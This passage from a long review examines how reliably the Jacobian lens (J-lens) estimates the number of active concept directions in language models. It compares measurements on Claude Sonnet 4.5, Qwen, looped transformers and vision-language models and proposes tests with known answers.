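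The test may have understated what the J-space can hold, because the model saw the question "Who treated someone?" only after the sentence. Its activations at the end of the sentence therefore could not reflect that question. Gurnee and colleagues found that the question a model sees before a passage can affect which words enter the J-space. When the question was about the passage's time setting, "past" appeared among the top J-lens words as the model read the passage. It did not appear when the question was only about the next word, although the model still continued in the past tense. Asking about roles before the sentence might bring more role information into the J-space.

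Dawlah and colleagues also removed the ten most active J-lens directions at the token that named the person. In Gemma-3-27B-IT, accuracy on roles fell from 99% to 74%, but the model still matched people to professional cues 92% of the time. Removing random directions did not lower accuracy on roles nearly as much. Removing the J-lens directions did little harm in Qwen. In Gemma-3-12B it also hurt the matching task, so that result is hard to interpret. J-space directions can therefore affect accuracy on roles even where a probe can barely read roles from them. Perhaps later layers use the word "doctor" to look up a role that the model stores elsewhere.

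In a third experiment, pushing activations along a fitted role direction changed which person the model named but affected the binding no more than control pushes did. This is weak evidence against an effect on the binding, because the team's check that its edits were strong enough failed in all three models.

A list of active words therefore may not determine what the model represents. Suppose the directions for "doctor", "nurse", "driver" and "treat" are active. The occupancy is four, but any of the three people could have treated either of the other two, which gives six possibilities. If the rest of the activation determines who treated whom, the four directions represent the words but not the relation between them.

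It is also unclear how a count should include the relation. If the model had a separate direction for each person in each role, 1,000 people and two roles would need 2,000 directions. If it represented people and roles separately and linked them in some way, it would need 1,002 directions plus the links. This is a harder version of the "blue square" problem with SAEs, and it would remain even if every concept had its own token.

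### Which directions survive the averaging

The J-lens may also leave out concepts that do have a token, because averaging the Jacobian can cancel their effects. Ostrow and colleagues work out when this happens. For context c, let K be the Jacobian from an activation to the final activation τ tokens later. Let G_c be the average of K over these lags, and J the average of G_c over contexts. For a direction v of length 1, they define three quantities:

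a(v) = average over contexts and lags of ‖Kv‖

ρ_τ(v) = (average over contexts of ‖G_c v‖) / a(v)

ρ_c(v) = ‖Jv‖ / (average over contexts of ‖G_c v‖)

The first is the typical strength of the effect. The second is 1 if the effect points the same way at every later token, and it falls as effects at different tokens cancel. The third does the same for contexts. When we multiply the three, the denominators cancel:

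‖Jv‖ = ρ_c(v) ρ_τ(v) a(v)

A direction therefore needs a strong and consistent effect to stand out in the average. Suppose one direction has a constant effect of strength 1. Another has an effect of strength 3 that reverses at every token, so it averages to zero over an even number of lags. A third has an effect of strength 3 that is steady within each context but reversed in a quarter of contexts. Its context coherence ρ_c is 0.5, so its average effect has strength 1.5.

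This affects every word direction. The J-lens direction for a token q is

j_q = Σ σᵢ ⟨uᵢ, w_q⟩ vᵢ

where the vᵢ are perpendicular input directions, σᵢ is the length of Jvᵢ, uᵢ is the direction of Jvᵢ, and w_q is the token's row in the unembedding matrix. If σᵢ is near zero, vᵢ contributes almost nothing to any word direction, even if it strongly affects the model's words in particular contexts.

Averaging probably loses information that changes quickly from token to token, such as part of speech. Gurnee and colleagues report that low-level syntactic and bookkeeping features dominate the SAE entries outside the J-space, and they interpret this as a sign that the J-space serves flexible reasoning. But the averaging might have removed many of these features even if the J-space had no such role. Their variant that uses only the current token doesn't average over lags, and it found intermediate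 steps about as well as the standard J-lens. Cancellation across tokens therefore can't matter much for words like "spider", though it could still matter for syntax.

None of the three quantities depends on how much activations vary along v. Ostrow and colleagues give an example with two directions, where the first direction's effect is constant and the second's cancels, so only the first survives. If activations have variance β along the first and 1 along the second, the surviving direction's share of variance is β/(1 + β). Changing β can move this share anywhere between 0 and 1 without changing the J-lens. The theory is therefore compatible with the J-space's small share of variance but doesn't explain it.

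One test of the theory used artificial text in which tokens occasionally reveal the positions of three hidden pointers, each on a ring of places. In one version, each pointer had a different probability of staying put at each step (0.8, 0.9 or 0.95) and otherwise jumped at random. A pointer that stays put longer affects more later tokens, so its a(v) is larger. A two-layer transformer learned to predict this text about as well as possible, and its J-lens ranked the pointers in the predicted order in every training run.

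Next they made the pointers rotate at different speeds, which lowers ρ_τ. The order matched the prediction in every run at one layer and in all but one run at the other. In a third version, a preceding key could reverse the meaning of what the token revealed, which lowers ρ_c. The order again matched the prediction, but the results were noisier, and the pointer whose effects should have cancelled across contexts kept much more coherence than the theory implied.

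The ranking tests all use toy models, so they don't show which concepts cancel in Claude. Ostrow and colleagues also computed 768 individual Jacobians in each of four open language models, and found that the averaged Jacobian's strengths along its main directions followed a clearly different pattern from the individual Jacobians' strengths. They also propose a family of lenses that weight later tokens in a rotating pattern, which preserves fast-changing information and cancels steady information. In the artificial text, these lenses picked out pointers by speed. If they work in language models, they could recover some of what the J-lens averages away.

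Yan and colleagues found that averaging may hide weak content in another way. A small share of position pairs accounts for most of the Jacobians' total squared strength. Many of these pairs link a token to itself or a close neighbour, and others involve a few positions that influence, or are influenced by, many others. A lens built from only the strongest 10% to 20% of positions recovered intermediate concepts significantly better. The remaining positions appear to add noise, which could keep some weakly active words out of the count.

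### Whether the early layers are really empty

Occupancy near zero in the first third of Claude Sonnet 4.5's layers could mean that those layers lack verbalizable content or that the lens can't detect it. Yan and colleagues' measurements on Qwen3-8B give a reason to suspect the lens. The error from treating the remaining layers as linear and the error from non-Gaussian activations were both largest in early layers and shrank towards the output. The J-lens would therefore be inaccurate in early layers whatever they contained.

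A modified lens provides more direct evidence. In *R-Lens*, Blank, Bhatia and Nanda (2026) leave the model's forward computation unchanged but calculate the derivatives differently. They report clearer readings in early layers, fewer irrelevant words and some relevant concepts that the J-lens misses entirely.

*J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts*, a collection of fitted lenses, gives the rules for this change. One rule applies to a common step that multiplies a number x by a gate between 0 and 1, where the gate depends on x. At x = −2, the gate is about 0.12, so the output is −0.24. The true slope is −0.09, because a small rise in x also opens the gate further. The R-lens treats the gate as fixed and uses a slope of 0.12, which has the opposite sign but gives the step's actual output when multiplied by −2. The R-lens therefore tracks each step's output rather than the exact effect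 of a small change. If it gives better readings of early layers, using exact slopes over many layers may be part of the J-lens's problem.

But a clear reading doesn't measure occupancy, because a few recognisable words could appear in an early layer without 25 directions beating a random control there. Lenses can also show a word too early. On one prompt whose hidden steps are "Mars" and then "red", the tuned lens already shows "red" in layers where the J-lens still shows "color". The tuned lens is trained to predict the model's output, so it can pick up early clues to an answer before the model has computed it.

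One result from Gurnee and colleagues favours the view that early layers really contain less. The tuned lens applies a linear map and adds a constant. In roughly the first third of the model, the linear map did almost nothing, and nearly all the tuned lens's advantage over the logit lens came from the constant, which is the same for every input. Training therefore found little in those activations that a linear map could use to better predict the next token. But this result only concerns next-token prediction, and an early layer could represent "spider" without any linear sign of the answer "8".

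The R-lens readings make it likely that the J-lens exaggerates how empty the early layers are. But they don't show that these layers hold as much verbalizable content as the workspace layers. The switch from smooth to abrupt responses around layer 38, which also appears in whole activations, suggests that something in the model does change there.

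## Whether the figures depend on the model

The figures of about 25 active word directions and under a tenth of the variance come from Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model that Gurnee and colleagues used by default. They repeated some results on the smaller Haiku 4.5 and the larger Opus 4.5, but say they do not know how the J-space scales with model size. Other researchers have since fitted the J-lens to open models with between 2 billion and 397 billion parameters. They have mostly looked for the same kinds of concepts and effects, and those who measured size used different rules from Anthropic's.

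The range of workspace layers also comes from one model, Sonnet 4.5, where it runs from about 38% to 92% of the model's depth. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, repeats this range but calls those layers the J-space. By that definition, the J-space would include more than half of the model's layers, although the J-space component can be a small part of the activation at each of them.

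### A replication on Qwen

The invited commentaries by Dehaene and colleagues include an independent replication of some of the findings on an open model. Neel Nanda carried it out with Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia on Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B. They averaged Jacobians over 25 passages of 128 tokens, while Anthropic used 40 times as many passages.

The Qwen results that Nanda discusses in detail cover which words the lens finds and what happens when an experimenter changes them. On some prompts, replacing the direction for the answer worked about as well as replacing the direction for the intermediate step. In Claude's workspace layers, replacing the intermediate step worked significantly better than replacing the answer, so Qwen may not separate the two steps as cleanly as Claude does. The team also tried the method on a Qwen model with 397 billion parameters, using four passages. It did reasonably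 well on their tests, though they checked it less carefully. These results suggest that the lens works on models of very different sizes, but they don't include an occupancy or a share of variance.

Counts may differ between models with different vocabularies. Qwen has many Chinese tokens, and some of them express a whole phrase. Four tokens that mean roughly "what does this mean" or "this sentence" appeared in the readings when the text was ambiguous, for example after a line of verse that could have been prose. Pushing activations away from these directions seemed to make Qwen worse at working out the context, although Nanda calls the results preliminary. He suspects that models with mainly English vocabularies represent something similar but have no single token for it. If so, the J-lens would find a direction for it in Qwen but not in Claude, even though both models represent it.

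### Models that reuse their layers

*Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (Wang and Reid, 2026) is the most direct attempt to count active words in other models. It compares Qwen3.6-27B with two looped transformers, which run the same layers several times before they produce a token. Ouro-2.6B runs its whole stack of 48 layers four times. Huginn-0125, which has 3.5 billion parameters, runs four middle layers 16 times. Counting each run separately gives Ouro 192 layers and Huginn 68, the latter close to Qwen's 64. Wang and Reid fitted all the lenses on the same 1,000 Wikipedia passages.

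A lens aimed at Ouro's final output showed only punctuation in the first three loops. Lenses aimed at the end of each loop showed meaningful words from the second loop onwards, so the apparent lack of content came from the choice of lens. Wang and Reid therefore used several lenses for each looped model and compared layers at similar distances from their lens's target layer.

They rebuilt activations with a form of gradient pursuit, as Gurnee and colleagues did, but counted differently. A word fills a slot at a token and layer if its direction is among the first 25 chosen and its weight is at least 5% of the activation's length. They then tracked a set of words related to the prompt and its answer, and added up the slots those words filled in each layer over the whole text. A layer with 20 filled slots could have one word active at 20 tokens or 20 words active at one token. Their "occupancy"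 is a different quantity from Anthropic's, and it has no random control.

In the main example, a question about what the largest land animal eats, Ouro's last loop had 22.3 slots per layer in the middle band (layers 24 to 40) and 16.6 per layer outside it. But the band contains only 17 of the 47 layers measured, so it had fewer slots in total, about 380 compared with 500. Someone who looked only at the totals would conclude that most of the activity lies outside the band.

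The band's lead also shrank when Wang and Reid allowed 50 directions instead of 25. They take this as a sign that the extra directions no longer correspond to extra content. That makes sense, because directions that match an activation only by chance should appear both inside and outside the band, which would reduce the difference.

Qwen had no slots below layer 20 for related words that never appeared in the text. Between layers 24 and 48, it had 42 slots for such words and 326 for words that did appear. The zero depends on the 5% cutoff, since without it the program filled slots at every depth. On this prompt, the number of slots did not decline after the middle of the model. The last eight layers had about 19 slots each, slightly more than the average of about 15 per layer between layers 24 and 48.

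Huginn's results show that the choice of lenses can create a trend. With lenses aimed at only four points in the model, the number of slots seemed to grow steadily with depth, as if content were accumulating, because later layers lay closer to the points their lenses were aimed at. Most of the rise disappeared when Wang and Reid added a lens for every pass through the repeated layers. Most passes then had between 31 and 44 slots, with a jump to 92 in the last layers before the output. By a simpler count based on the eight highest-ranked words, adding lenses raised Huginn's total from 638 slots to 1,622 on the same text.

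Wang and Reid also repeated the experiment with lists of 80 words. When they ranked words by J-lens score, an average of 0.7 list words remained readable towards the end in Qwen, 1.8 in Huginn and 2.4 in Ouro. With pursuit and no cutoff, the averages were 2.0, 3.6 and 4.9, but the 5% cutoff reduced Qwen's to 0.1. Ouro, the smallest model, had the highest average under both methods. They conclude that these numbers measure how much the method can detect rather than how much the models remember.

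They compare the results with about 25 words in the original, which is Anthropic's occupancy figure. The original list experiments instead gave about six words for unrelated lists and nearly 80 for lists from one family. The gap between Claude and these models may therefore be much smaller than they suggest.

Other effects carried over unevenly. Swapping a concept in Qwen changed the answer as intended in 42% of 192 trials, close to the 40% Wang and Reid cite for the original. But when they added a concept that Qwen was not already using, it never ranked in the top 100 candidates for the model's report of its own thoughts. In Ouro, the added concept ranked first in 31% of cases, and in Huginn it never did. A J-space that works for one purpose in a model may therefore not work for another, which makes a single size harder to compare between models.

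### Shares of variance and chance

Wang and Reid also measured how much of each activation the chosen directions reproduce. With 50 directions, the average was 4.3% in Qwen, 10.2% in Huginn and 21.5% in Ouro. With 25, the averages work out at about 3.9%, 6.4% and 16.8%. At first sight, Qwen's J-space looks a little smaller than Claude's, and Ouro's looks much larger.

The comparison doesn't hold, because Anthropic's figure is an excess over random directions and these are raw totals. The totals also measure how much of the activation itself is reconstructed, without first subtracting an average. By the rough estimate given earlier, with a vocabulary of about 150,000 tokens, the size Wang and Reid give, the best 25 random directions would reproduce about 13% of any activation in 2,560 dimensions, 9% in 4,096 and 4% in 8,192.

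Ouro's 16.8% is only slightly above the chance figure for 2,560 dimensions, the width of Phi 2, another small model. Much of Ouro's lead over Qwen could therefore come from its narrower residual stream. Wang and Reid instead note that the three models' shares rank in the same order as the ease of decoding their activations into words. Both explanations fit the three data points, and a random control in each model would help to distinguish them.

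Qwen's 3.9% is below the chance figure of about 4.4% for 8,192 dimensions, the width of Llama 3.1 70B, and Qwen, with 27 billion parameters, is unlikely to be wider. If each of the 25 J-lens directions had added more than its random counterpart, their total would have exceeded the random total. So for the average activation measured, Anthropic's stopping rule with this kind of control would have stopped before 25 directions.

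This doesn't mean Qwen has fewer active concepts than Claude. The average may include early layers, where the J-lens works poorly. A large part of each activation may also be the same for every text. If the J-lens directions mostly miss that part, they will reproduce a small share of the total, however well they capture the rest. Subtracting the average activation first would remove this problem.

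### Vision-language models

A vision-language model converts an image into vectors that a language model can process together with text. In *Probing the "Conscious" Mind*, Huang and Wang (2026) fitted J-lenses to nine such models from three families: Qwen3-VL with 2, 8 and 32 billion parameters, Gemma 3 with 4, 12 and 27 billion, and three sizes of DeepSeek-VL2. Their comparison covers the widest range of sizes and families, but it mostly examines the geometry of the word directions and how well they can be used, rather than how many are active.

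They measure geometry by the fraction of dimensions needed to keep 90% of the squared length of the word directions, after subtracting the average direction. The fraction is higher when the directions for different words spread across more dimensions. In Qwen and DeepSeek, it rose sharply around the start of the layers that Huang and Wang identify as the workspace. In the 4-billion and 27-billion-parameter versions of Gemma, it stayed low through much of the model and rose mainly near the output. In the 12-billion-parameter version, it stayed low throughout.

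The model families therefore differ in the dictionary that any count would start from. This alone could give Gemma a lower occupancy than Qwen, because crowded directions fall behind the random control sooner, as they may in Claude's early layers. In all nine models, though, the token the model was about to produce became readable mainly within the estimated workspace. Huang and Wang placed the workspace's boundaries by hand, partly using such readings, which weakens this evidence. They point out that the readings therefore cannot confirm the boundaries.

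They also tested how many prompts the lens needs, using only one of the nine models, Qwen3-VL-8B. They fitted the lens with 1, 5, 10, 100 and 1,000 prompts and compared how similar the arrangement of word directions was from layer to layer. The contrast between early and late layers was visible with one prompt, and the pattern at 100 closely resembled the one at 1,000. Occupancy could still change with the number of prompts, since it depends on small differences between directions at a single layer.

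One of their examples shows how many directions a single concept can take. They gave Qwen3-VL-8B a picture of the Canadian flag, subtracted the average activation for other countries' flags and rebuilt the difference from 25 word directions. "Canada" and "Canadian" had the largest weights, followed by "maple". Describing this one country used all 25 directions, but the program would have kept adding words up to that limit in any case.

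Huang and Wang's causal test gives the best evidence that model size matters. The models had to name the capital of the country whose flag they saw. For each country, the researchers chose 25 directions and replaced the activation's component along them with the component from a run on a plain grey image. In all three model families, this spoiled fewer correct answers in larger models. Larger models may keep more of the country information outside those directions, or have other ways to reach the answer. Either way, 25 directions may account for less of what a large model relies on, even if the number of active directions stays the same.

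### The measurements together

A dash means that these studies report no measurement of that quantity. The shares for 25 directions follow from the percentages that Wang and Reid report.

| Model | Measure | Setting | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Active directions | Beyond a random control, workspace layers | about 25 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Share of variance | Excess over random directions | under 10% |
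| Qwen3.6-27B | Active directions | Beyond a random control | – |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Share of squared length | k = 25; k = 50; no control | 3.9%; 4.3% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | List words found | Ranking; pursuit with k = 25 | 0.7; 2.0 |
| Huginn-0125 | Active directions | Beyond a random control | – |
| Huginn-0125 | Share of squared length | k = 25; k = 50; no control | 6.4%; 10.2% |
| Huginn-0125 | List words found | Ranking; pursuit with k = 25 | 1.8; 3.6 |
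| Ouro-2.6B | Active directions | Beyond a random control | – |
| Ouro-2.6B | Share of squared length | k = 25; k = 50; no control | 16.8%; 21.5% |
| Ouro-2.6B | List words found | Ranking; pursuit with k = 25 | 2.4; 4.9 |
| Nine vision-language models | Active directions | Beyond a random control | – |

### What can change a figure on its own

Several features of the model and the method can change the result without any change in the concepts that the model represents.

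Width is probably the model property that affects occupancy most, because the random control gets weaker as the space gets wider. Suppose, with invented numbers, that at every width the i-th best J-lens direction adds 4%/i of an activation's squared length, so the first adds 4%, the second 2% and the third 1.33%. With 100,000 evenly spread random directions as the control, the count stops at roughly 13 in 4,096 dimensions, 30 in 8,192 and 65 in 16,384. A researcher who saw occupancy rise this way with model size could easily mistake it for a growing workspace.

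A fixed cutoff avoids this effect. Wang and Reid's cutoff of 5% of the activation's length corresponds to 0.25% of its squared length, if the directions barely overlap. With the same invented numbers, 16 directions would pass in every model. However, a fixed cutoff doesn't correct for chance, so more accidental matches would pass in a narrow model than in a wide one.

A larger vocabulary offers more ways to name a concept, including duplicates. On a question about Italy's old currency, Wang and Reid found both the English and the Chinese word for Italy active in Qwen, so one country had two directions. But a larger vocabulary also makes the random control stricter. Increasing the vocabulary from 100,000 to 250,000 tokens raises the contribution of the 25th random direction in 4,096 dimensions from about 0.30% to 0.34%.

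The choice of layers matters most when researchers combine readings from several of them. In Anthropic's list experiments, for example, sampling more layers could have raised the number of words counted as present but not lowered it. Occupancy at a single layer doesn't have this problem, although a median across the workspace still depends on where researchers set the workspace's boundaries.

Studies also fit the lens on different text. Anthropic used text similar to Claude's training data, Wang and Reid used Wikipedia, and Huang and Wang used questions about images. Even with the same text, the averaging rule can change which concepts the lens finds. Yan and colleagues built a lens from only the strongest positions, and Huang and Wang report that it did better on five of six tasks in Qwen3-8B.

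Subtracting an average activation can matter even more, at least for images. Huang and Wang showed Qwen3-VL-8B 128 pictures of objects and read words from the average activation over the image tokens at a late layer. The object's name was among the top ten words for 0.8% of the pictures. When they subtracted the average activation for ordinary photographs from these same activations, the figure rose to 69.5%.

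The limit k and the control determine where the counting stops. Going from 25 to 50 directions adds about a tenth to the share in Qwen but more than half in Huginn. Wang and Reid found no point on these curves where the gains drop off sharply, and they call 25 a convention for the looped models.

### A comparison that could settle it

The most useful comparison would start within one family, such as the three sizes of Gemma 3 or Qwen3-VL, because models in a family usually share a vocabulary and a similar training recipe. A researcher would fit each lens on the same text, subtract each layer's average activation, and run pursuit well past 25 directions at every layer. The control would need as many random directions as there are tokens, with the same spread along each axis as the J-lens directions. Publishing the full curves of what each direction adds would let others apply a different stopping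 rule.

The researcher should then count in two ways, once against the random control and once with a fixed cutoff on the excess over that control. If only the first count grows with model size, the model's width is the likely cause. If both grow, larger models probably have more words active at once. If both stay near 25, the figure would seem less specific to Sonnet 4.5.

Even models in the same family differ in depth and training as well as width. Wang and Reid acknowledge a similar problem in their comparison, which uses one model of each design, so design, scale and training all vary together. Training several small models on the same text, with only the width changed, would isolate the effect of width.

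Comparisons between model families need one more step because their vocabularies differ. The researcher could restrict the dictionary to words that are single tokens in every model and merge forms such as "Dog" and "DOG". This would exclude Qwen's Chinese phrases and probably lower every count, but any remaining difference could not come from one model having more tokens for the same idea.

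## How the estimates are tested

Even if the estimate stayed near 25 in every model, it could still be wrong, because the method could make the same mistake each time. The estimate depends on three claims: that the model uses the J-lens directions in its computation, that the boundary of the J-space is in the right place, so the rest of the activation doesn't do the same job, and that the occupancy rule returns the right number of active directions. Most of the published evidence concerns the first two.

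### Whether the model uses the directions

Swapping "spider" for "ant" changed the model's answer from 8 to 6, but this doesn't quite prove that the model uses the "spider" direction as an intermediate step, because that direction might contain a little of the direction for "8". The swap would then have changed the answer directly. Gurnee and colleagues checked this by making swaps at different depths. Swapping the intermediate words took effect about 17% earlier in the model than swapping the answers. If the "spider" swap worked only by changing a hidden "8", both swaps should have taken effect at the same depth.

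They also located intermediate steps without the J-lens. For (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, they averaged activations over many prompts in which the first result was 21 and over many in which it was some other value, then added the difference between the two averages to one layer at a time. This changed the answer when done around layer 71, where the J-lens had first ranked 21 at the top. Doing the same for the second result, 42, changed the answer around layer 79, which also matched the J-lens.

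The model's weights also act differently on J-lens directions than on others. In the workspace layers, the next layer's neurons amplify J-lens directions up to about ten times as strongly as random directions, while they amplify the output directions of single neurons no more than random ones. In another test, Gurnee and colleagues rotated the whole set of J-lens directions, which keeps every angle between them but breaks their relation to the model. The attention heads that best relay the original directions from token to token did so much more strongly and faithfully than the heads that best relay the rotated ones.

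The evidence is much stronger for some words than for others. In one experiment, the researchers swapped one country for another, such as "France" for "China", and checked whether the model gave the new country's capital, language and continent. These swaps put the intended answer first in 42 of 48 trials, but swaps between number words never did at normal strength. The model may calculate with small numbers outside the J-space, or its representations of them may not line up with the directions for the number words.

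Even a successful swap doesn't show that the model treats a word direction as a single unit. Ostrow and colleagues point out that each J-lens direction is a weighted mixture of the response directions that survive averaging, and that pursuit selects a few of these labelled mixtures. If two words share most of one response direction, swapping either could change the answer even though the model has only one variable there. Successful swaps therefore don't establish how many separate things the directions represent.

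### The split test

Gurnee and colleagues tested the boundary with concept representations that did not come from the J-lens. They prompted the model with "Tell me about" followed by a concept, recorded the activation just before its reply and subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. They then used gradient pursuit with 16 directions to split the resulting vector into a J-space part and a remainder. The J-space part accounted for a median of only 6% to 7% of the vector's variance.

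The researchers then prompted the model to choose an item from a category, such as a sport, and name it. They swapped its choice for an item outside its ten most likely answers, using either the J-space parts of the concept vectors or the remainders, and rescaled the changes to equal size. The new item reached the top five outputs in 59% of trials with the J-space parts and 5% with the remainders. Swaps along plain J-lens directions succeeded in 88% of trials.

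A part with 6.5% of a vector's squared length has about 25% of the vector's length, while the remainder has about 97%, so the remainder was nearly four times as long as the J-space part before rescaling. Because of the rescaling, the test compares each part's effect relative to its length, rather than its contribution in an ordinary run. But size alone doesn't explain the result, because when the researchers added the parts to a user's message and asked the model to report an implanted thought, the remainder produced few correct reports even at several times the strength.

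The remainder might have had its small effect by causing later layers to put the concept back into the J-space. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues repeated the swap while holding the relevant J-lens coordinates at their values from an undisturbed run. The remainder's effect fell to zero on naming and almost to zero on reporting implanted thoughts.

For naming, the method itself may partly cause this fall. In the last few layers, the J-lens direction for "Rugby" is almost the same as the direction that sets the output score for "Rugby", so holding that coordinate fixed at every layer would stop the model from saying "Rugby" whatever route the information took.

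A version with two-step questions largely avoids this problem because the researchers swapped an intermediate concept rather than the answer. For each concept, such as a country, they averaged activations over prompts that implied it through different clues without naming it, then subtracted the average for all the intermediate concepts. This time they used 25 J-lens directions, which accounted for about 10% to 15% of the variance.

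| What they swapped | Share of 90 prompts with the intended answer |
|---|---|
| Plain J-lens directions | 60% |
| J-space part | 61% |
| Remainder | 28% |
| Remainder, with J-lens coordinates held fixed | 6% |

The 28% shows that the remainder contains information the model can use, and the drop to 6% suggests that the model mostly uses it through the J-space. Some of the coordinates the researchers held fixed may belong to words close to the answer, so the true drop could be smaller.

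In another experiment, instructions affected representations inside and outside the J-space differently. Gurnee and colleagues told the model to imagine that a piece of JavaScript code was written in Python. This raised "python" in the J-lens readings, but the reading from a probe for real Python code hardly changed after they removed the probe's J-space part. Across four such properties, including verb tense and capital letters, text that actually had the property shifted the probe's reading by three to six standard deviations. A real past-tense sentence strongly shifted the tense probe's reading, while "past" stayed far down the J-lens ranking.

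These tests support a division between two kinds of representation, but they don't locate it precisely. One test used 16 directions for the split and the other used 25, and neither shows whether the 26th direction behaves like the 25th or like the remainder. Some of the model's workspace may also lie outside the J-space. In the early workspace layers, the next layer's neurons amplify the SAE entries most closely aligned with the J-space even more than they amplify the J-lens directions. Gurnee and colleagues take this as a sign that the J-lens only partly captures the representations the model uses.

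### Removing the ten strongest directions

If the model relies on the J-space for some kinds of thinking, removing its contents should impair those kinds and leave others intact. At each token, across a band of layers, Gurnee and colleagues found the ten most active J-lens directions and removed the activation's component along each. They exempted directions for words among the model's ten most likely next tokens, to avoid deleting the model's upcoming output. The light, medium and heavy versions of the test covered different ranges of layers.

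The removal test covered fourteen tasks. Five stayed at or near Claude Sonnet 4.5's normal score even under heavy removal: answering multiple-choice exam questions, picking the odd one out, finding an answer in a passage, classifying sentiment and judging whether a sentence is acceptable English. Seven fell well below the score of an intact Haiku 4.5: decoding a Caesar cipher, completing analogies, summarising, answering trivia questions, answering two-step factual questions, translating and writing sonnets. The other two tasks used the same set of mathematics problems, and the model did much better under removal when it could write out its steps than when it could not.

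Gurnee and colleagues conclude that the model needs the J-space for flexible reasoning but not for routine processing. However, the tasks it could still do without the J-space required it to choose, classify or copy, while those it failed required it to produce its own text. Removing the J-space might therefore damage the model's ability to find the right words, especially as the researchers spared only likely next tokens and not words the model planned to use later. The mathematics results suggest that this is not the full explanation, since writing out the steps requires more text but made the model more robust to the removal.

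A control experiment compared the medium version with the removal of random directions on the two-step questions and on next-token prediction in ordinary text, but not on the full set of fourteen tasks. The strength of this control depends on how the random directions are chosen. In 4,096 dimensions, ten arbitrary directions contain only about 0.24% of an activation's squared length, whereas the ten best matches among 100,000 random directions contain about 4%. Removing ten arbitrary directions therefore disturbs the activation much less than removing ten that match it well, even if they match only by chance.

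A control of equal size avoids this problem. Gurnee and colleagues used such controls when they asked models to describe their own experience. Removing J-space content sharply reduced experiential language, while other changes of the same size left it close to normal. Using the same kind of control on the fourteen tasks would make the removal results more convincing.

None of this tests the count, because the researchers set the number of removed directions at ten. They could test it by removing directions in blocks, for example the 11th to 25th and the 26th to 40th, and comparing each block with a control of equal size. If only the blocks up to about the 25th direction did more harm than their controls, the model's behaviour would give the occupancy figure some support.

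### A decision outside the J-space

Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, got nearly the opposite result from the split test. They studied what models do with an answer supplied by a tool or a user. For instance, a model might have to work out 4 × 28 + 15 after reading that a calculator gave 137. The correct answer is 127, so the model can either answer correctly or follow the calculator.

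The test used two runs, one in which the model adopted the value it was shown and one in which it did not. Pursuit with 25 J-lens directions split each activation at the token where the model decides into a J-space part and a remainder. The whole activation, or just one of these parts, was then replaced with the corresponding piece from the other run. In Llama-3.1-8B, the replacement was made in layers 19 to 30 of 32. The table shows how often each model then gave the supplied value as its answer.

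| Part replaced | Llama-3.1-8B, of 60 items | Qwen3-8B, of 60 items |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28 | 25 |
| Whole activation | 0 | 13 |
| J-space part | 28 | 25 |
| Remainder | 0 | 15 |
| Random subspace | 28 | 25 |

Replacing the J-space part had no effect on these totals in either model. Replacing the remainder had as much effect as replacing everything in Llama, and 83% as much in Qwen. The J-space still contained relevant words, although the verdict they described did not control the answer. Where Llama processed a clue that the supplied value was wrong, the J-lens showed "but", "incorrectly" and "instead".

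This result could differ from Anthropic's partly because Kawada and Kellis exchanged the parts at their natural size, whereas Gurnee and colleagues rescaled them in the naming test. Suppose the J-space part has three times the remainder's effect per unit of length. At equal size, its effect would be three times as large. At natural size, if it has 6.5% of the squared length, its effect would be about 0.76, against 0.97 for the remainder. Both results could then be correct for the same activation. These totals also count only final answers, so they could miss a modest effect.

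But Kawada and Kellis found the same separation with anywhere from 5 to 200 J-lens directions, even though the J-space part should be much larger with 200. They also rebuilt Llama's activations from the 25 largest SAE entries per layer, and swapping that part produced 75% of the full effect. So a small number of directions can capture much of the decision if they come from a suitable dictionary.

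The two experiments also test different computations. To name a sport or use an unstated country, the model must supply a concept itself. Accepting a calculator's result can be closer to copying, and finding an answer in a passage was one of the tasks the model could still do after the J-space's strongest directions were removed. Kawada and Kellis found that the supplied value's influence passed from the value's position in the text to the answer position about 79% of the way through Llama's layers. The calculator experiment also used arithmetic problems, and Anthropic's own swaps worked worst on number words.

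So the results don't directly contradict each other, but they do rule out the broader claim that if a model can talk about a decision, whatever settles that decision must lie in the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues don't make this claim, and they expect automatic computations to bypass the J-space. But they also say they can't predict which tasks will need it, and suggest that independence from the J-space could define "automatic". Any decision found outside the J-space would then count as automatic, and no result could contradict the theory. For a fair test, someone would have to classify tasks as automatic or not before checking whether they use the J-space.

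It would also help to run both experiments on the same model, once with the parts at their natural sizes and once with them at equal size. If in both versions the J-space part controlled two-step answers but not whether the model accepted supplied values, the difference would come from the tasks. This still would not show that 25 is the right count, because 25 is a setting in these experiments.

### Tests of different lenses

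The alternative ways of calculating the J-lens gave similar readings of intermediate words. Gurnee and colleagues also scored each version by how much the model's output changed when they removed the direction for a known intermediate word. The scores were fairly similar, although versions that ignored changes in attention patterns sometimes scored higher.

Both tests depend on one word that should be strongly active, while the occupancy depends on the weakest words that still count, so a change in the lens can affect the two very differently. In the invented example where the i-th best direction adds 4%/i of an activation's squared length, the count was roughly 13 in 4,096 dimensions. Suppose another recipe tilts each direction by 45 degrees in its own random way. Each contribution then halves, to 2%/i. The top word still adds more than four times as much as the best chance match, so the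 lens would still rank it first, but the count falls to about 5.

Some proposed lenses also change what the count is meant to include. Yan and colleagues suggest ignoring each token's effect on its own position, in the hope of keeping only what they call sparse concepts. Such a lens could read those concepts well and still give a different occupancy, because it would be designed to leave out other active words. Running the occupancy rule with every recipe would show how much the figure of 25 varies.

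### A test with a known answer

The most direct way to test the count would be to apply the occupancy rule to activations whose true count is known. Gurnee and colleagues report no such test.

Researchers have used planted answers to test related questions. Ostrow and colleagues hid three pointers and checked the order in which the J-lens ranked them, but not whether it could be used to count them. Michaud and colleagues' simulation of an SAE comes closer to a test of counting, since counting the SAE's entries would have given more than thirty times the number of features found.

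For the J-space, a researcher could add together a chosen number of J-lens directions, say 0, 10, 25 or 50, with strengths like those that pursuit finds in real activations. The researcher would then add noise that resembles the rest of an activation, run the occupancy rule and compare its count with the number of directions planted. With no planted directions, the count should be close to zero.

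Realistic noise is hard to make. If the noise is what remains of a real activation after pursuit, pursuit has already removed its best matches with the J-lens directions. Few chance matches would be left to inflate the count, so the rule would look more accurate than it is. Random noise with the same variance along each axis would restore the chance matches but would lack the extreme values found in real activations. Testing with both kinds of noise would show how much the choice matters.

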